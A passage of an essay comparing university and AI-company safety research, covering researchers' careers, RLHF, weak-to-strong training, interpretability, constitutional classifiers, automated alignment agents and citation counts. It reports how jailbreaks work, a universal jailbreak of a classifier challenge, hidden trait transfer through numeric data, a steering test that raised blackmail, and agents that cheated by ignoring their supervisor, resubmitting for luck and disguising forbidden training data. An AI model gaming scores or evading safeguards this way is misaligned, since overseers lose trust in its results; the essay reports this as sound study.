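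(student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − supervisor's score).

The best score is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the best score is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed far better than its supervisor, especially when the researchers reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task that matters more for RLHF.

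Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024. In April 2026 he was briefly chosen to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests leading AI models. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays a *Washington Post* report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from unnamed sources, in which the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded.

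Alexander Wei moved from safety to capability research. Working with Nika Haghtalab and Steinhardt at Berkeley, he proposed two reasons why safety-trained models still comply with some harmful requests. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, for example when an attacker tells it how to begin its answer. A model may also understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding that rarely appears in safety training, without recognising that it should refuse.

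At OpenAI, Wei helped lead work on an experimental model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Brown, the former fellow, also worked on it. Wei recalled that when Steinhardt asked him in 2021 to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025, he predicted a score of only 30% on the MATH benchmark. After learning to measure AI progress in a safety group, Wei helped speed it up. Better reasoning can also help a model apply safety rules, but that wasn't the project's aim.

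### Professors who took company jobs

Abbeel became a Berkeley professor in 2008 and worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, before returning to the university. He later co-founded a robotics company, joined Amazon in 2024, and took charge of its research on frontier models in December 2025. The centre's page still lists only his professorship and his past job at OpenAI.

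By February 2024, Dragan was leading Google DeepMind's safety and alignment organisation while keeping her Berkeley post. Roger Grosse also combined his professorship at Toronto with alignment research at Anthropic. During Bowman's long leave at Anthropic, colleagues at New York University such as He He could take over some of the supervision.

David Duvenaud went back to Toronto after an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led work on testing models for dangerous behaviour such as sabotage. Soon after returning, he and his co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that people could lose control of society. As a professor, he didn't need an AI company's approval to publish it, though he could perhaps have published it while at Anthropic too.

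Students can benefit when their professor also works at a company. The professor knows which problems the company's researchers face and may be able to offer access to models. But the professor also has less time for them, and a student may hesitate to criticise an adviser's other employer.

### How much companies gained

University groups supplied some of the companies' most senior safety staff. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan had 30 authors, at least four of whom (Shah, Emmons, Turner and Dragan) had studied, taught or been postdocs at the Berkeley centre. Shah and Dragan helped direct the whole programme. At Anthropic, Bowman and Perez led alignment research, and Bau's former postdoc Samuel Marks also joined the company.

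Still, the university groups trained only some of the companies' safety researchers. Most of the plan's authors came from elsewhere, and companies had safety researchers before these groups had many graduates. Dario Amodei trained in physics. Jan Leike, who led alignment teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic, earned his doctorate in Australia with Marcus Hutter, a theorist. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has no doctorate.

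Not everyone who joined a company worked on safety there. Of the five Berkeley graduates in the table who went to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, three clearly did (Shah, Emmons and Toyer). Dennis had studied how to generate training environments that are difficult for an agent but still solvable, and had co-written the paper on attacking KataGo. At Google DeepMind he helped lead work on the first version of Genie, which learned from videos of platform games to generate new playable games. A system like Genie could provide varied tests of an agent's safety, but it could also help companies train more capable agents.

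### What universities lost

Two studies of AI researchers in general suggest that departures to industry do harm. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities founded fewer AI companies and raised less money. The effect was strongest when the university lost tenured professors or specialists in deep learning. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers with more influential papers were more likely to move to industry. Their citations rose after the move, but the gain faded.

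Neither study measured safety research, and starting a company takes different skills from criticising one. But when an adviser leaves, the university may train fewer researchers. If a professor supervises six students at a time and each takes five years to finish, a ten-year move to a company would mean about 12 fewer doctorates, unless the university hires a replacement or colleagues take more students.

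The safety groups have partly made up for this by producing new professors. Raghunathan, Henderson and Jin all advise their own students, and people can certainly study AI safety at more universities now than in 2016. The loss is more serious when a professor leaves halfway through a student's doctorate, or when the few people who know a subject well all work for the same companies.

Independent critics are harder to replace. Russell reported giving hundreds of talks and interviews in the year to April 2023. In the same period he advised governments and called for a pause on giant AI experiments. An employee of a leading AI company would have found it difficult to campaign publicly for a pause. Until May 2024, OpenAI also had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and could threaten to take away their shares if they refused. It released former employees from most of these agreements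 after journalists revealed them. A month later, Russell endorsed a letter in which current and former staff of several AI companies asked for the right to raise concerns publicly.

Company researchers sometimes speak out, as Marks did about xAI, but criticising a competitor is safer than criticising an employer. They may also prevent harm by objecting privately, though outsiders can't count those objections. Researchers who rarely criticise their company in public may therefore still have influence, but the public depends on the company to listen to them.

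### What they would have done otherwise

Nobody knows whether these people would have worked on safety without the university groups. Shah changed fields during his doctorate because he became convinced that AI safety was important, so the centre plausibly made a difference to him. Hendrycks might have entered the field from any good doctoral programme. A company gains little from hiring a graduate for a safety job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, but it may gain a great deal if the graduate would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

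It is equally unclear which researchers would have stayed at universities if AI companies hadn't hired them. Someone who left for Anthropic might otherwise have become an independent professor or joined a trading firm. Interviews wouldn't settle this, because people are bad at judging what they would have done.

Open Philanthropy could provide better evidence, because it turned down about 1,100 applicants for its first four classes of fellows. If it kept its rankings, a researcher could compare the lowest-ranked applicants it accepted with the highest-ranked ones it rejected, since the two groups were probably very similar when they applied. A large difference in how many later worked on safety would suggest that the fellowship caused it. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and with only 30 fellows in those classes, it could miss a moderate effect. It would also measure the effect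 of the fellowship rather than of a safety group.

### A doctorate or a short fellowship in 2026

People entering the field in 2026 don't need to start with a doctorate. MATS places people with experienced researchers for about three months and lets some continue for another six to twelve. It planned for about 120 fellows in summer 2026, far more than the Open Phil AI Fellowship chose in five years. Owain Evans, a Berkeley researcher affiliated with the centre, takes on people through MATS and Astra, a similar programme.

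In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently, and about 1% were working on AI capabilities. People working on alignment were probably more likely to reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other alumni worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS also chooses people who already want to work on safety, so even the highest figure wouldn't show that three months of training led them to do so.

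Short fellowships can produce important papers. In 2025 the Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le, working with Evans and others, studied what one model can pass to another through apparently meaningless data. They made one model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different starting models. A company that trains one model on another's output could pass on a harmful tendency in the same way, and a filter that looks for bad words wouldn't catch it.

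Experienced supervisors, computing power and a well-chosen question made that project possible in months. A doctoral student has more time to learn which questions are worth asking and can recover from a year in which nothing works. A three-month fellow has little time to recover from a failed project, so mentors have good reason to offer projects that are likely to succeed.

The doctorate's main disadvantage is its length. A student who starts in autumn 2026 will probably finish in 2031 or later, when the models studied in their first papers will be out of date. Burns, Treutlein and Jenner all moved to companies within about three years of starting, so their doctorates worked more like long fellowships. For someone with research experience who mainly wants to join a company safety team, MATS or a company fellowship is now probably the better choice. Anthropic's fellowship offers a more direct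 path than any university group can, and the company says more than 40% of its first fellows later joined it full time.

A future professor still needs a doctorate almost everywhere. A doctorate also makes sense for someone who wants to develop an unfashionable idea or learn difficult mathematics. People can do both a doctorate and a fellowship, since a student can spend a summer at MATS and a fellow can apply to doctoral programmes afterwards with a paper already written. But if most good applicants go straight from a fellowship to a company, universities will have fewer people to hire when current professors leave, and fellowships may eventually run short of independent mentors.

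## University and company work compared, problem by problem

Companies and universities have worked on many of the same safety problems, often with the same people at different points in their careers. Companies usually got a method working at scale first, but the idea behind it was often older and came from academics, many of whom had nothing to do with AI safety.

### Training on people's preferences

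Academics trained machines on people's ratings and comparisons well before AI companies took an interest. Riad Akrour and colleagues in France published one method in 2011, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University published a related one in 2012. Both groups worked on very simple tasks.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), all six of them at OpenAI or DeepMind, made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A second network learned to predict those choices, and the agent, which was given no reward function, learned to increase the reward this network predicted. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

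Christiano and colleagues predicted people's choices from rewards using a standard formula for human choice that DPO later relied on. If one clip's predicted rewards total 2 and another's total 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 71%.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as agents trained on the true reward. Even with 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on only some of seven Atari games, and the Q*bert agent never learned to pass the first level from human feedback. It isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function for a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

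People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so its rallies were very long.

OpenAI researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's answers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the training reflected what people wanted from the model.

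The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not on human values in general.

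Anthropic then replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers using these principles, and trained a model on the revisions. Next, a model used the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still compared answers for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones trained on human feedback about harm, and it rarely gave evasive answers.

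The main university contribution at this stage was Stanford's direct preference optimisation, which came later and made the training simpler.

### Whether these methods came from the Berkeley centre

The citations give little support for tracing RLHF and Constitutional AI to the assistance games of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as people sometimes do. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows Wilson's. The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* also treats their work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods.

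"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites the centre's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and notes that its own method "could also be seen" as a special case in which the human can only state preferences. It doesn't present the centre's work as the source of the method. The InstructGPT and Constitutional AI papers cite nothing by Hadfield-Menell or Russell. The Constitutional AI paper describes its work as an extension of RLHF and credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai.

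The methods also use uncertainty differently. The robot in the off-switch game defers to people because it is unsure what they want. The 2017 system had several reward predictors that could disagree, but the researchers used the disagreement only to choose which clips to show people. The agent maximised the average prediction, so it had no similar reason to defer.

Berkeley may have influenced the 2017 paper informally, in ways citations don't show, since Christiano finished his doctorate there that year. But its clearest contribution was trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm used in the paper's robotics experiments. John Schulman had developed it with Pieter Abbeel and others in 2015, as a Berkeley doctoral student, a year before the centre opened. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by a Berkeley team that included Abbeel and Dragan, later built on the 2017 paper's framework.

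### Supervising stronger models

*Concrete Problems* described the difficulty of supervising an agent when people can't check everything it does. The problem gets worse if the agent understands its work better than they do, but nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on the flawed labels of a model about as capable as GPT-2, then measured how much of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels the student closed. They called this share the performance gap recovered (PGR), and a PGR of 1 means the student closed the whole gap.

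The student could simply have learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped that it already knew how to do the task and needed the labels only to learn which task to do. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. With an extra term in the training loss, it recovered nearly 80%. The loss was then

(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer),

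where CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives a label low probability. Suppose the supervisor says "no", the student leans towards "yes", and α is 0.75. The loss is then smallest when the student gives "yes" a probability of 75%, so it can keep its answer. With α = 0, training would push it all the way to "no". The danger is that the student also becomes more confident when it is wrong and the supervisor is right.

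Partly because the method did worse at predicting people's preferences, Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They also noted two ways their experiment may be too easy. A future model may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas GPT-4 had little training in imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of human-level work on these tasks, while no superhuman examples exist for a future model to train on.

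This idea came partly from a university group at Berkeley, where Burns had led the work on contrast-consistent search. Both projects depend on a model already representing the right answer. OpenAI added its private ChatGPT data and a family of models whose training computation varied by a factor of ten million.

University researchers then took up the problem again. Along with the paper, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on supervising superhuman models, including fellowships for graduate students. In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues at Stanford proved that, under certain assumptions, a student model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extended this kind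 of result to another measure of error and warned against training the student for too long, because it then starts to fit its supervisor's mistakes.

### Finding features inside a production model

One neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Dictionary learning tries to explain a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a very long list. It searches for directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ ≥ 0 that make

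‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

small, where x is the list of activations. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second discourages using many features at once. For example, suppose x = (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second and 2 of the third reproduce x exactly. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the method chooses the single feature.

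Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced a method of this kind at Cornell in 1996 to explain how the brain might process images. Olshausen, by then at Berkeley, helped apply it to a language model in 2021. In autumn 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside the large companies, showed that the method found understandable features in small language models. A team at Anthropic separately showed the same thing that autumn.

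In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. Some responded to concrete things, like the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to errors in code or descriptions of deception. When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

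The dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of its features were never active in the sample the researchers checked. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that such features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent, and made the approach a lower priority. Anthropic meanwhile used related methods to trace how features influence one another, and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it.

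Anthropic's 2026 work relies less on long lists of features. In April, its researchers looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions, and found that strengthening the one for desperation made blackmail more likely in a test. This method is close to the Center for AI Safety's representation engineering. In another Anthropic technique, the natural language autoencoder, one copy of a model describes activations in words and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description. In *LatentQA*, Steinhardt's group had already taught a model to describe activations. Reconstruction adds a check, but a description with false details can still contain enough information to pass it.

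Academics who studied vision developed the basic mathematics, and Anthropic had the engineers and the access to try it on a commercial model. University groups contributed methods that companies later developed further, as well as smaller, more detailed studies, such as the one of the GPT-2 circuit.

### Constitutional classifiers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still be jailbroken by prompts that get around the refusal. A "universal" jailbreak works on nearly every question in a dangerous subject, so a non-expert could use it to get the model's help through a long process such as making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Anthropic to stop universal jailbreaks with separate classifiers that check the user's request and the model's answer. The classifier for answers runs as the model writes and can stop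 it partway through.

As in Constitutional AI, the researchers start with written rules, in this case about what content to allow or block. Language models use the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and further models translate and reword these to produce training data. If a new danger appears, the team can change the rules and generate new data.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No participant got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

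This early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a better-targeted one, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals of real users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the early version, so the study doesn't show that the later one would withstand them as well. When Anthropic let the public attack an updated version in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

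*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduces the compute needed by using a more compute-intensive classifier only when a lighter one flags something. If, hypothetically, the lighter check added 1% to the compute for every conversation and sent 2% of conversations to a check that added 24%, the average increase would be 1 + 0.02 × 24 = 1.48%. The newer system also evaluates each answer together with the preceding conversation, and uses probes that read the model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal introduced simple probes of this kind in 2016.

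University researchers contributed to the classifiers mainly by attacking models. Sharma and colleagues designed the answer-checking classifier partly to stop attacks like the automated one by Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson. Some of their team also came from the university groups. Ethan Perez was a senior adviser on the project, and the co-authors included Samuel Bowman and Ruiqi Zhong, the latter of whom had written several papers with Steinhardt.

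### Why companies and universities produced different work

Lack of computing power, the usual explanation for why universities didn't do this work first, accounts for some of these cases much better than others.

| Work | What it required | Could a university group have done it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, 2017 | About $25 of computing and five hours of comparisons for an Atari game | Yes |
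| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3's parameters, 40 contractors and customers' prompts | Only with smaller models and other prompts |
| Weak-to-strong training, 2023 | Unreleased models and ChatGPT data | Partly, with open-weight models |
| Dictionary learning, 2024 | The internal activations of Claude 3 Sonnet | Only on open-weight models |
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Hundreds of attackers and real users' requests | It could have built them, but not measured their effect on Claude's users |

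The 2017 experiments were cheap enough for almost any computer science department. OpenAI and DeepMind probably had an advantage because several of their people were very good at making deep reinforcement learning work, which was difficult and unreliable then. By 2022 such work also needed specialised staff. Bai had 50 co-authors, and their paper separately credits people for building the reinforcement learning software, making the models run efficiently and maintaining the computing cluster. A doctoral student would have to do most of these jobs alone or leave them undone.

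Safety teams at companies don't always get the computing power they want either. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that funded and produced the weak-to-strong work. When he resigned in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

Access to training data and unreleased models is harder to replace than computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its models' behaviour in cybersecurity incidents. The company could not find a single cause, but suspected that changes to its training environments had since reduced the biased reasoning involved. Outsiders can test Claude for the same reasoning, but they can't compare its training environments. Even so, access didn't guarantee that Anthropic's researchers would notice the problem. The company admitted that its tests before release had not revealed such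 severe misalignment.

That admission shows that companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings, but they choose what to disclose. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their classifiers for security reasons, which is sensible but makes the work harder to reproduce. University researchers can more easily publish an attack on a commercial product or a long list of flaws in RLHF, as the Carnegie Mellon and MIT groups did. However, they often can't tell whether a company has already fixed what they found.

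### What open-weight models and access programmes changed

By 2026, much of the companies' safety research used models that anyone could download. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that all projects in Anthropic's fellowship programme use open-weight models. Google DeepMind has released dictionaries of features for its open Gemma models since 2024. Making the first set took roughly 15% as much computation as training one of the models, which would have been too much for most professors. A student can now download the dictionaries and start interpreting features the same day.

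Access programmes for closed models mostly offer credits for querying them, as the OpenAI fellowship does. Researchers can use these credits to run a benchmark or test an attack, but not to do dictionary learning, which needs the model's activations. The exceptions, such as Transluce's planned six weeks inside OpenAI, are short and depend on the company's approval.

Researchers also can't tell from open-weight models whether a method works on the models companies sell. In the Anthropic study, a training method that almost closed the gap between two small open models gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Discovering this required access to Anthropic's training system.

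### Automated researchers and 28 human ones

That method came from an AI agent. In the April 2026 study, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, a place to run code and a shared forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, and their work cost about $18,000. The method also worked on mathematics (0.94), but less well on code (0.47). Some agents tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, and instructed the student to give that answer and ignore its supervisor.

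Anthropic chose this problem because a program can score each attempt. Many known safety failures also have benchmarks, so agents can work on those too. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that retrained a model to reduce failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten kinds of failure and compared them with people. The team had ties to both universities and companies. Chen was an Anthropic fellow with a New York University address, Wen was at Berkeley, and Kirchner, now at Anthropic, had worked on the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI.

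For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and earlier results, propose a way to train a small open-weight model, train it for about half an hour, and receive a score. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, which it measured partly with MMLU.

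The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed, as a percentage. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

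The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, which Chen and colleagues implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison strongly favors the agents, because the people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest score also exaggerates how good a method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best score would be about eight points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. That is a poor result,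 but a researcher who had seen that one benchmark score wasn't improving could have tried to fix the method.

In its summary of the study, Anthropic prominently compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed with the 20% that people closed. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of six human ideas, good and bad. Anthropic also says in the summary that the best automated method performed 20% better than the best human one, which would mean that the best person closed roughly two thirds of the gap.

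Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also outperformed the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Cost is another reason to take the agents seriously. One agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding processor costs. The researchers received $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

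A separate experiment tested the value of human guidance more directly. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. But all the agents began with a review of published research, so they already had human ideas to draw on, and the experiment tests only whether one more suggestion helps. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents also stayed close to published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on earlier work. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly Stanford's DPO.

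Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment with only about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released version. The score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results on, and it covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the company could skip the rest of its safety training.

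Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted a method to try for a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Agents are much harder to trust on tasks that have no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues, argues that much of alignment research consists of such tasks. Agents and people could overlook the same mistakes in this work and become confident that a dangerous model was safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

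For now, the field probably has less use than it did a few years ago for people who can only suggest another training method for a well-measured failure, and more use for people who can recognise a new failure, build a good test for it and notice when an impressive result is wrong. Universities may find it harder to teach these skills, because students have usually learned them by working on small, well-defined problems, which agents can now attempt 150 times in two days. Students could still do those projects as exercises, but conferences may not want to publish the results.

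## What counts of papers and citations show

A few well-known papers can't show how much safety research companies and universities do overall. Counts of papers and citations give a rough idea, but two recent counts seem to conflict. In one, three companies have far more citations for safety research than any of six leading American universities. In the other, most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have no known connection to the companies, nonprofits and funders best known for safety.

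### University papers and company citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research from five companies and six universities. The search found 795 university papers and 383 company papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025.

These figures count a whole paper for an institution even if only one of 20 authors worked there. For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues therefore used fractional authorship, which credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI and the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets half a paper and 50 citations. This reduces the universities' total to 438 safety papers and the companies' to 255. The universities' total falls more, probably because more of their co-authors worked elsewhere.

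Although the universities published more, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The table gives the fractional totals for all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
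| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

Anthropic is near the bottom of this table but ahead of every university in safety citations, presumably because so much of its work is about safety.

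The universities and the companies also studied different subjects. Research on bias came mainly from the universities, which also published 53 papers on misinformation, compared with the companies' eight. Publishing more papers on a subject did not always bring more citations. The universities' 53 papers on medical uses had 880 citations, while the companies' nine had 1,239.

### Problems with the comparison

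The dataset contains only an earlier version of InstructGPT, one of the most influential papers on training models with human feedback, and that version has no citations. The paper itself had about 13,000, more than all of Berkeley's generative AI research in the table. Adding them would raise OpenAI's total from 17,709 to nearly 31,000. This mistake makes the companies look less influential than they were and shows how much a total can depend on one paper.

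The totals look wrong too. Strauss and colleagues say they started with 9,439 papers, but the "All Generative AI" row of their table covers only 8,261 (6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies). The missing 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers, so the row seems to leave them out. This is probably a labelling mistake and doesn't affect the comparison.

A more serious problem is that Strauss and colleagues use a broad definition, which includes research on privacy, bias, policy and the general testing of models. They kept papers that contained at least one word from a list that included "control", "evaluation" and "testing", then had a language model (named as o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another) discard the irrelevant ones. A benchmark of general ability could easily pass both steps.

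In other ways, the search was too narrow for judging the university groups. A paper had to mention a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", which would normally exclude work on assistance games or attacks on Go programs. The search started in 2020, so it also missed the first certified defences and randomised smoothing. It left out the nonprofits, and the six universities it covered didn't include Toronto, Cambridge or Montreal.

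Company papers also attract more citations in AI generally. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study by Färber and colleagues, who found that papers with company authors received significantly more citations and online attention than papers from academic institutions alone. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies, and finds that these papers are more insular and more biased towards recent work. The gap in safety citations may therefore have little to do with safety. Companies have computing power and unreleased models that universities lack, but the companies' products also bring publicity to their papers.

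### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts, and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as safety research. Safety's share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

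Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, when many university researchers were working on it. Interpretability has since overtaken it and has the most papers overall (657), followed by alignment training (457). Some newer topics have very few papers. Only nine are about AI control, which aims to prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to.

The analysts also checked the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments against a list of safety organisations, training programmes, funders and the main AI companies. They could retrieve about 2,300 of the papers and verified a connection to the list for only about 600. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection, compared with 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. So about 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85%, came from outside the listed organisations.

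Most of the growth therefore came from outside the dedicated safety organisations, but not necessarily from outside the university groups. A student of Zico Kolter or Jacob Steinhardt may list only Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley on a paper, so the search could easily miss the connection. The analysts estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with organisations on their list. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from about 16% to 17%.

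The acknowledgments show that the field has spread far beyond its first main funder, Open Philanthropy. Researchers thanked it in only about 5% of the safety papers, though those 120 papers are 12 times as many as thanked the next philanthropic funder.

### Dividing the credit

Google DeepMind led 42 of the conference papers and had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had at least one author on 74, and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies had authors on at most about a tenth of the safety papers.

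Different counting rules can give an organisation very different credit for the same paper. Suppose nine researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and one at Google DeepMind write a paper together. Fractional authorship gives Google DeepMind a tenth of the credit. The conference analysis gives it no credit when it counts papers by who led them, and credit for one paper when it counts any affiliation. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 list of research on the safety of transformative AI, would have given it half, because the list split credit equally between organisations.

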